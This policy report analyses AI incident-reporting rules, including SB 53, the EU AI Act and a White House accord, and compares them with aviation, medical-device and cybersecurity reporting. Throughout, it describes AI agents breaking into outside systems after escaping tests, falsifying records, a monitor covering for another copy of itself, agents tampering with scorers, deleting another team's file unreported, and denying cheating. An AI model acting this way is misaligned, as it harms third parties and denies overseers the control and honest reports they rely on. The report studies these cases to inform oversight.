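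The objection is correct, but a monitor is easier to trust than an agent. A monitor can work without passwords or an internet connection, so it has less power to cause harm. The company can also measure its performance by planting dangerous steps among the real ones and counting how many it flags. Greenblatt and colleagues used planted examples to catch a monitor that was covering for another copy of itself. But a new kind of attack may not resemble anything the company thought to plant, so the test may not show whether the monitor would flag it.

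Automated monitoring does not remove the need for human judgment either. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the on-call staff let the cyber test continue. Supporters therefore reply that a law should cover the people who receive the alarms, including what they must know and when they must halt the system. Such a law could still let software do nearly all of the monitoring.

### The White House Accord

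The best-known alternative to a mandate is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the accord that AI company leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

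1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** The team confirms that the controls and monitoring work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
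3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of independent board members.** The committee oversees the people who run the controls, receives their reports and the auditors' reports, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers requires a person to approve what a model does. Like Green, the signatories rely more on institutions than on individual reviewers, but they disagree with him about who should decide. Green would make an agency justify its system to the public before using it. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

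Supporters of self-regulation see that freedom as an advantage. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories as writing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Developers know their own systems best and can change a control within days, while a legislature may need years. The four layers are also sensible. A good checking team at OpenAI might have connected what staff saw in late May with the alarm of 27 June.

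It is less clear that the Accord changed what the companies do. Deutscher notes that they had already adopted several of the practices, and that existing controls do not always work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI needed someone who could make its executives act on the warnings. A board committee could do that only if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

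The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it also has no penalties or timetable, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. Companies can leave the Accord at any time, although Trump compared it to "a constitution".

The White House created the Super Intelligence Force to put the Accord into practice. Stan points out that the task force had no statutory authority or budget when Trump named its leaders. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says the task force may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In American finance, a private body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, can fine and expel brokers. But federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public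 to join, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without similar legal backing would have little power over a company that preferred to leave.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says existing security laws would punish companies that neglect safety. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after harm has occurred, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Even then, the laws may not apply. Fischer and Presta note that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

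Companies sometimes withdraw voluntary commitments. In 2018 Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the list. Companies are probably most tempted to withdraw commitments when competition is fierce.

Several proposals would keep the signatories' approach but make it harder to abandon. Representative Ro Khanna welcomes independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. In July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept AI companies' offer to develop common standards if governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. The Accord says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

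A law requiring the four layers would not require anyone to approve an agent's individual steps, so most objections about cost and speed would not apply. It would add little burden for signatories that intend to keep their promises. It would mainly affect companies that never signed and signatories that later decided not to keep their promises.

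## Which events each reporting rule would catch

California's SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of the six AI agent cases of 2026, but at least four of them meet the federal definition of a control incident. The table below applies both rules to the six cases, as well as Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (which covers general-purpose models) and the broader reporting duty that GovAI proposes. It also includes two events from outside the laboratories, one in which a user injures himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about suicide, and one in which a recruitment tool rejects qualified women.

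Each verdict depends on the quoted words. A dagger (†) marks a point that an official or a published analysis has addressed. The other verdicts are this report's own applications of each rule's wording to the known facts, and no authority has confirmed them. The federal guidance is voluntary, so "reportable" in that column means only that the event fits the definition.

| Event | SB 53 | EU, Article 55 | Federal control incident | GovAI's proposal |
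|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not reportable†: no "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed†: "serious harm to property"; "research, testing and development" | Reportable: "significant uninstructed actions" | Reportable†: "evaluation" |
| Medicare portal | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Disputed: same words as for Hugging Face | Reportable: "significant uninstructed actions" | Reportable: "internal use" |
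| Three companies (Gemini) | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Disputed: same words as for Hugging Face | Disputed: "uninstructed" | Reportable: "evaluation" |
| Visa applications | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Not reportable: no listed harm | Reportable†: "intended task scope" | Disputed: "near misses" |
| Philadelphia tip | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Not reportable: no listed harm | Disputed: "implicit" policies | Disputed: "near misses" |
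| Epoch AI's website | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Not reportable: no listed harm | Reportable: "may or may not affect an external party" | Reportable: "near misses" |
| Chatbot and self-harm | Not reportable: no "loss of control" | Disputed: "directly or indirectly leads to" | Not reportable: no "agents" | Disputed: depends on the law it amends |
| Biased hiring tool | Not reportable: no "frontier developer" | Not reportable: not a "general-purpose" model | Not reportable: no "uninstructed actions" | Not reportable: no "frontier" developer |

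The Gemini case is hard to place under the federal definition because the model had orders to break into a company of that name. Google could say that the model did as it was told. But NIST, NSA and CISA list an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example of a control incident, which is close to what happened. They also list unauthorised communications with outside parties, which would seem to include the Philadelphia tip, although Anthropic's instructions did not forbid the model from filling in ordinary forms.

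### Why California did not count the Hugging Face intrusion

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

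Neither statement identifies the words that the intrusion failed to meet. Arnold and Llerena had worked through them in July. Three of SB 53's four triggers require actual harm, which left only the trigger for deception. That trigger has three parts, and an event must satisfy all of them:

- **The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer.** Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
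- **It must do so outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. It had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company, so the intrusion arguably met this part too.
- **The event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".** This was the hardest part to satisfy, since the intrusion injured nobody, cost little money and was a long way from killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

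The officials' conclusion was reasonable on the evidence they had. METR later found that agents had falsified some of their records, which makes the first part easier to prove. The third part remains doubtful. A lawyer could argue that some 700 agents cooperating to break into a company is evidence of a greater risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, but the same argument would apply to most advances in hacking skill.

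Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer doesn't have to report an event until it has established that the event was deceptive and showed a greater risk of catastrophe, even though officials need the report to find out whether either is true.

OpenAI now supports a lower threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's proposal to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents would meet that test, and the Gemini case probably would. The visa applications and the false murder tip would not, because the models used public forms. Whether the attempts on Epoch AI's website qualified would depend on how a regulator read "could". This threshold would have caught the year's most serious cases, but not the alarm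 of 27 June, when OpenAI could still have prevented one of them.

### Why the EU's answer is uncertain

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, but that does not prove the law required it to. OpenAI had good reasons to report either way. It has signed the Code of Practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

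Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In late November, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

One legal difficulty is that the closest match on the Act's list of harms to what Hugging Face suffered is "serious harm to property". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats damage to property as serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. Copying four private code repositories would probably fail that test, because Hugging Face could still use them. However, the draft covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. The Commission's non-binding guidance for those models does count cybersecurity breaches.

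The Act also does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) reports that this exemption does not cover testing in the real world, but that nobody is sure what happens when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. On one reading, the exemption depends on what the developer planned, so it applies here because OpenAI planned a closed test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. On the other reading, the exemption ends when the model starts acting on other people's computers. That fits the purpose of a safety law better but is hard to reconcile with the text, because the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does deliberately to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

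Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face intrusion reportable but think that future incidents may not be, possibly because of which models were involved. OpenAI had already put one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the market, so Article 55 could apply to it. If the next agents to escape all run on unreleased models, a developer could argue that Article 55 does not apply. Even in the Hugging Face case, the link to a released model is weak. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI held an unreleased research model chiefly responsible.

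A company may also use a model for its own work long before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines a reading under which a general-purpose model stays outside the Act until its release, unless the company builds it into an internal system and puts that system into service. The paper points out that if the Act also excluded those internal systems, it would cover less capable models used inside companies but miss the most capable ones. That would be odd, because the Act places extra duties on the most capable models.

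OpenAI's filings do not show a clear threshold for reporting. The company sent the AI Office a report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, although nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems" after a software distribution service. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

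### Two harms outside the laboratories

The man who injured himself after talking to a chatbot suffered worse harm than anyone in the six agent cases. Read naturally, SB 53 would still not require a report, because the chatbot was performing its ordinary function and only one person was hurt, while the law's threshold is more than 50. The case is not a federal control incident either, because the chatbot took no action beyond conversation.

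Article 55 comes closer to covering this case. If the chatbot runs on one of the largest models, that model's provider must report an event that "indirectly leads to" serious harm to health. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems counts a hospital stay as serious, as well as a psychological illness that prevents day-to-day functioning. It treats the AI system as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. That is very hard to judge here because the man might have hurt himself anyway, and a provider that waited for certainty would almost never report.

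The hiring tool shows a different gap. Its maker is a small software company, so no frontier law applies. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act should cover the tool from December 2027, and the draft guidance gives recruitment software that excludes candidates by gender or ethnicity as an example of a reportable breach. But the guidance limits the duty to breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale". Neither a rejected applicant nor the employer can tell from one application whether the tool is biased. Lowering the severity threshold would not help with that, because somebody would still have to compare the results for hundreds of applicants before there was an event to report.

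### How many reports a very wide duty could produce

Opponents of a broad reporting duty fear that it would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Nobody has published how many uninstructed actions agents take in ordinary use, but recent tests allow a rough estimate.

On 1 December 2026 the safety testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

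Suppose a developer's agents carry out one million runs a day and cheat as often as the agents in Gray Swan's test. The one million figure is invented and may well be low, since OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face intrusion covered billions of runs. If the developer detects every case and the law requires a separate report for each, the number of daily reports is the number of daily runs multiplied by the cheating rate.

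| Model | Runs with cheating | Reports a day | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 | 2.9 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41,000 | 15 million |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 | 29 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 | 229 million |

The rate for Claude comes from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. If all 36 spent eight hours a day only on reports from the developer with the best-behaved agents, they would have about two minutes for each report.

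The real total could be very different, partly because Gray Swan's scenarios presumably give agents an opportunity to cheat, which many everyday tasks do not. The lowest score, 0.8%, also rests on very little cheating. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra could have cheated in only one scenario, and only one time in five there.

Rates also vary with the task. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises and found attempts to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. In one run, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code to reach internet services outside the institute. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

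Developers would also miss some cases and so fail to report them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when the testers asked them.

Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, one developer would file about 29,000 reports a year at the lowest rate, so the fear is justified for a duty to report every uninstructed act. But nobody in this debate proposes such a duty. The federal definition covers only "significant" actions, and GovAI asks for reports of near misses, not of every broken rule. The danger is a law that leaves "near miss" undefined, because a cautious company might then report the deleted file.

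### Three ways to reduce the number

Filtering incidents by severity would do the most to reduce what officials have to read. The law could require an individual report only when an agent gets into another organisation's systems without permission. Anthropic found three such incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, or about one in 47,000. At one million runs a day, that rate would produce about 21 reports a day, or 7,800 a year. Requiring a report for every act of cheating would produce 2.9 million a year at the lowest cheating rate. The real number of break-ins should be much lower than 7,800, because Anthropic's figure comes from hacking tests with faulty containment, and most agents do other work.

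The filter would also remove warnings such as OpenAI's alarm of 27 June. Adding escapes from a closed test environment to the list would keep such warnings and add only a modest number of reports, since escapes should be far rarer than cheating. But developers and regulators would need to agree on how to rate severity. Under the federal practices, each developer is to set its own criteria, and a common scoring system is left to future work.

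Developers could group the less serious acts by the flaw that caused them. If one developer's 2.9 million acts in a year came from 200 flaws (another invented figure), it could file 200 reports, each describing one flaw and stating how many acts it caused. One report on agents that delete other people's files would be more useful to an engineer than thousands of separate notices.

Grouping can also reveal harm that no individual report would. Tech Policy Press describes a hacking campaign in which a state-linked attacker divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. It argues that the Commission's draft guidance would not clearly make such an attack reportable, because the harm came from the tasks combined. However, grouping could let a company place a serious event under a trivial heading. Requiring a full account of the worst case in each group would make that harder.

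Periodic summaries reduce the number of reports further. A developer that reported quarterly would file four a year, however many incidents its agents caused. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic summaries for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, so that companies can concentrate on repairs first. If a quick report would interfere with repairs, they would accept a simple notice followed by details later. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports, so that looking for problems doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. If other developers could prevent a similar escape in their own tests, a quarterly summary alone would reach them too late, so the short notice seems essential.

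The three methods work best together. A developer could send immediate notices of break-ins and escapes, and a quarterly summary of everything else, grouped by cause. With the figures above, it would send no more than about 7,800 break-in notices a year, plus escape notices and four summaries.

### What data would settle the threshold

A type of event is worth an individual report if

*p* × *v* > *c*

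where *p* is the chance that the report leads someone to prevent a serious harm, *v* is the cost of that harm, and *c* is the cost of writing and reading the report. Suppose each report costs $200 and a serious harm costs $5 million. Reporting is worthwhile if one report in 10,000 prevents such a harm, because the average benefit is $500. If only one in 100,000 does, the benefit is $50 and a summary would be better.

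Nobody knows *p* for any type of agent failure, so neither the Frontier Model Forum nor GovAI can yet show that it is right about near misses. To estimate *p*, researchers would need to know how often agents that escape a test then enter someone else's system, and how often a break-in follows the kind of alarm that OpenAI saw in June. They would also need the total number of runs, the rate of each type of act in ordinary use, and the share of those acts that monitoring detects.

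A government could collect most of this in a one-year trial. Developers would report every break-in and escape, count the lesser acts, and send full details of a random sample of those lesser acts. A sample of one in 10,000 would be enough to start with, or about 290 detailed reports from the developer with 2.9 million acts a year. The government could check the counts by planting known violations in a developer's records and seeing how many the developer's monitors found. If the same harmless shortcuts kept appearing in the sample, legislators could let developers report them only in summaries. If some types of act repeatedly came before break-ins, legislators should require individual reports of those types.

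## Whether mandates and legal protection produce useful reports

GovAI would require developers to report near misses, while the Frontier Model Forum would keep that reporting voluntary. There is little evidence from AI on which would work better, because the oldest American state reporting duty began only in January 2026. Other industries have tried both mandates and legal protection for much longer.

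A reporting rule can bring in more reports, improve what an agency and an industry know about their hazards, and reduce accidents. People often confuse these three results. More reports add little knowledge if they describe a fault that everyone already knows about, and a well-understood hazard still hurts people if nobody removes it. Most of the evidence concerns the number of reports, and very little concerns accidents.

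### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too soon. NASA (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines.

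In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme and promised not to discipline most people who reported promptly. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, pilots were wary of confiding in the agency that enforces the rules, so the FAA asked NASA to take over. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The FAA had offered leniency from the start, so sending reports to NASA instead probably did much to encourage reporting.

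The protection is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. Under the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot lacks competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
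- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. Afterwards they remove all identifying details and destroy the original report. They do not process reports of accidents or crimes. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, accident reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

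ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts from them, or about one for every 280 reports. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, for example, the airport said it would enlarge an X painted on the pavement and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use.

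The alerts are good evidence that reporting improved knowledge and sometimes led to repairs, but nobody can say how many accidents they prevented, a number NASA calls "unknowable". Flying in the United States has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over that period.

ASRS also works alongside compulsory reporting. Federal regulations in the eCFR require aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and of listed serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. This compulsory system also includes some legal protection, because the U.S. Code bars any part of the NTSB's accident report from use in a lawsuit for damages.

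Copying ASRS does not guarantee the same success. NASA runs a similar confidential scheme for railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. Pilots can report to ASRS without their airline's agreement, but railway workers can use their scheme only if their employer has joined, so reluctant companies can keep it from working. A voluntary scheme that depended on AI developers to sign up would have the same weakness.

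Reporting collisions between birds and aircraft is voluntary in the United States, yet one estimate in Wei and Heim's review is that the FAA's systems capture 91% of those involving commercial aircraft. One reason may be that pilots have little to fear from reporting a bird strike, and the damage is often easy to see. The false murder tip in Philadelphia, by contrast, embarrassed the developer and left no visible damage.

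### Compulsory reports with protection

The European Union both requires aviation workers to report safety incidents and protects those who do. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers must report listed events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, even if nobody is hurt. They have 72 hours to report, and their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential risk, it must send a preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally send the final results within three months.

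In return, governments may not normally take action over an unintentional violation that they know about only because someone reported it, and employers may not punish staff for what they report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. This is a sensible model for near misses in AI, although the evidence that it reduced accidents is weak. The regulation took effect across the EU on the same day, so there were no member states without it to compare against.

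Denmark applied a similar idea to medicine in 2004. Health workers must report events that harmed patients or could have, and employers, health authorities and courts cannot act against them on the basis of those reports. Patients who want someone held responsible use a separate complaints system. Hospitals filed nearly 6,000 reports in the first year. The yearly total passed 100,000 within a decade, partly because the system was extended to general practitioners, municipal care and patients. These figures show that staff will report in large numbers when reporting is mandatory and legally protected, but they do not show that Danish patients became safer.

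The United States plans to combine mandatory reporting with legal protection in cybersecurity. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), companies that run services such as power and banking would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Regulators could not use information obtained solely from a company's report to take action against it, and courts could not admit the report as evidence. If a company failed to report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could subpoena the information. The protections would not cover what the company then handed over, so companies would have a reason to report before CISA asked.

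But the duty has not taken effect. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the agency invited further comments in February. A government shutdown then postponed its town halls, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). CISA held them in June. Fein, Skeath and Leslie took this as a sign that the final rule might be taking shape (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

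*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Many companies had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. PwC cites an estimate that the proposed rule would affect 316,244 organisations, so an AI law that covered a dozen developers should be much easier to finish.

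### What mandates miss

Mandatory reporting can miss most problems, as it did with medical devices in the United States. Since 1984, manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries too.

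Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database, because the law requires it. But the requirement does not guarantee that reports arrive on time. Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million device reports from 2019 to 2022 in a 2025 paper in the *BMJ* and found that only about 71% had clearly arrived within the 30-day limit. The others were late or had missing or invalid dates.

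The FDA also let some manufacturers send summaries of known problems instead of individual reports. The journalist Christina Jewett revealed in 2019 that these summaries went into a database that doctors could not search. In 2016 the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. The FDA ended the programme and released the old records. If a law lets AI developers report minor failures in summaries, the totals should be public.

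Road transport has a faster duty. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order to more than 100 makers and operators of automated vehicles. It covered cars that drive themselves and also driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company had to report a crash if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash had a listed result:

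- a death
- an injury that needed hospital treatment
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an inflated airbag
- a vehicle that had to be towed away

The company had to file its first report within one day of learning of the crash. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars went into monthly reports.

NHTSA's relaxed version of the order took effect in June 2025 and allows five days for the first report. A tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable, and the monthly reports on self-driving cars leave out property damage of $1,000 or less. These changes reduce paperwork, but they also mean that crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. If reported crashes fell after the change, an analyst would have to remove the older crashes that the new rules exclude before concluding that the cars had become safer.

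Under this mandate, too, a company could file on time and leave out the most important fact. In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had already hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could compare the report with video of the crash, but in most AI incidents the only recording belongs to the company that files the report.

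Companies can also exploit a vague definition. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that answered NHTSA's requests for documents about safety defects by denying that the problems were defects or affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem NHTSA had identified.

### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = exposure × incident rate × share reported

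Exposure is how much people use the system, such as hours flown or miles driven. Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 near misses in one year and reports 10% of them, or 100. The next year it has only 500 near misses but reports 40% of them, or 200. The developer has become safer, but journalists would write that its incidents had doubled.

Aviation officials can welcome a rise in incident reports and worry about a fall. When ASRS received more than 100,000 reports in 2023, NASA called the surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) reports that crews in the US Air Force's transport and refuelling fleet were on course to file 543 voluntary reports in fiscal year 2025, down from 688 the year before, and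 treats the decline as a problem.

A fall in reports can also have harmless causes. In a voluntary programme for smaller operators, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, while rule violations fell from six to zero. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that seasonal effects and better safety could explain the drop, but that people may also have been reporting less. The number of reports alone cannot show which explanation is right.

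Publicity also changes the share of cases that get reported. Researchers estimated how many cases of a rare, dangerous muscle injury statins had caused and compared that with the number reported to the FDA. The FDA had received reports of about 5% of the cases linked to atorvastatin and 31% of those linked to cerivastatin. Reports about cerivastatin rose sharply after a letter warned doctors about it. Comparing the two drugs by raw report counts would have exaggerated the difference in danger about sixfold.

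NHTSA's first year of data had a similar problem. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, but it had many more cars with driver assistance on the road than most competitors, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically. Makers whose cars didn't do this learned of a crash only if a customer or the police told them.

Incident counts are more informative when analysts know how much a system was used. Researchers at Waymo combined NHTSA's crash reports with the 7.1 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver by October 2023. They found about 0.4 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo had an interest in the result, but outsiders could check much of it because the crash reports were public. The study did not test whether the reporting order had made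 any car safer.

The FAA warns that ASRS reports should not generally be used to measure trends, because NASA does not investigate most of them and many events go unreported. The FAA still considers the reports very useful for finding hazards.

### The studies that measured harm

The best evidence on harm comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is lost or stolen. States passed these laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not have one yet.

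Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made that comparison in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Since breaches caused at most 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, that is about 2% of all identity theft. An earlier version of the study found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*.

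In 2023 the legal scholar Aniket Kesari studied which kinds of data breach notification laws worked. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* quotes his point that these laws differ in whether companies must also tell regulators, who can enforce them, and how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone. Kesari compared each state with a weighted mix of other states. According to Wei and Heim, he found that requiring companies to notify the state's attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, and that data breach complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed a loophole in their exemption for encrypted data. Companies had used the exemption even when thieves also took the encryption key.

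Both studies count complaints, and a letter about a breach may prompt more victims to complain. If so, the true reduction was larger than the measured one. However, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether disclosure laws work "far from settled".

| System | Compulsory? | Legal protection? | More reports | Better knowledge | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | No | Yes, for individuals | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Not measured |
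| EU aviation, Regulation 376/2014 | Yes | Yes, mainly for individuals | No clean comparison | Analysis required by law | No clean comparison |
| FDA device reports | Yes | Limited | Many reports, with large gaps | Some, though the FDA hid summaries from doctors | Not isolated |
| Denmark, patient safety | Yes | Yes, for individuals | Strong evidence | Plausible | Not isolated |
| NHTSA's order | Yes | Little | Yes | Good where mileage is known | Not isolated |
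| CIRCIA | Not yet in force | Yes, for companies | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Breach notification | Yes | Little | Not the main question | Not the main question | Modest reduction in two studies |

The only two studies here that reach the third result therefore support mandates. But breach laws are designed to work partly by informing customers, and most AI laws are not. Customers who hear of a breach can freeze their credit or take their business elsewhere, and companies may improve their security to avoid the embarrassment. California's SB 53 keeps reports secret, so it can deter a developer only through the officials who read them. Kesari's finding about attorneys general is more relevant, because it suggests that having to tell a regulator can itself change what companies do.

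### How far the lessons apply to AI

Aviation and Danish medicine mostly protect individuals, such as pilots who fear losing a licence or nurses who fear losing a job. The AI proposals would mainly protect companies, which have lawyers and can weigh the likely consequences of reporting an incident against the chance that anyone finds out. The success of ASRS is therefore better evidence for protecting an engineer who reports a near miss than for limiting OpenAI's liability. American airlines also have company-level schemes, which *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* says generally rest on an agreement between the pilots' union, the airline and the FAA. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies have virtually no unions, so engineers would need legal protection.

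Confidentiality is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could have written it. If an agency told the AI industry that "a developer's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into a platform for sharing models", people in the industry would know which developer it meant. Limits on how regulators and courts may use a report would still work, because they don't depend on keeping the company's name secret.

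The small number of developers also has advantages. An agency could talk to each of them every week and check a sample of their logs, which would be impossible with 316,244 organisations.

AI products also change faster than aircraft. An airliner can stay in service for 30 years, so a lesson about its controls remains useful for decades. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, and by 1 December Gray Swan was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Europe allows three months for a final aviation analysis, which would often be too slow for a fault in one model. Lessons about passwords, internet access and who answers an alarm should last longer, because developers reuse the same infrastructure for new models.

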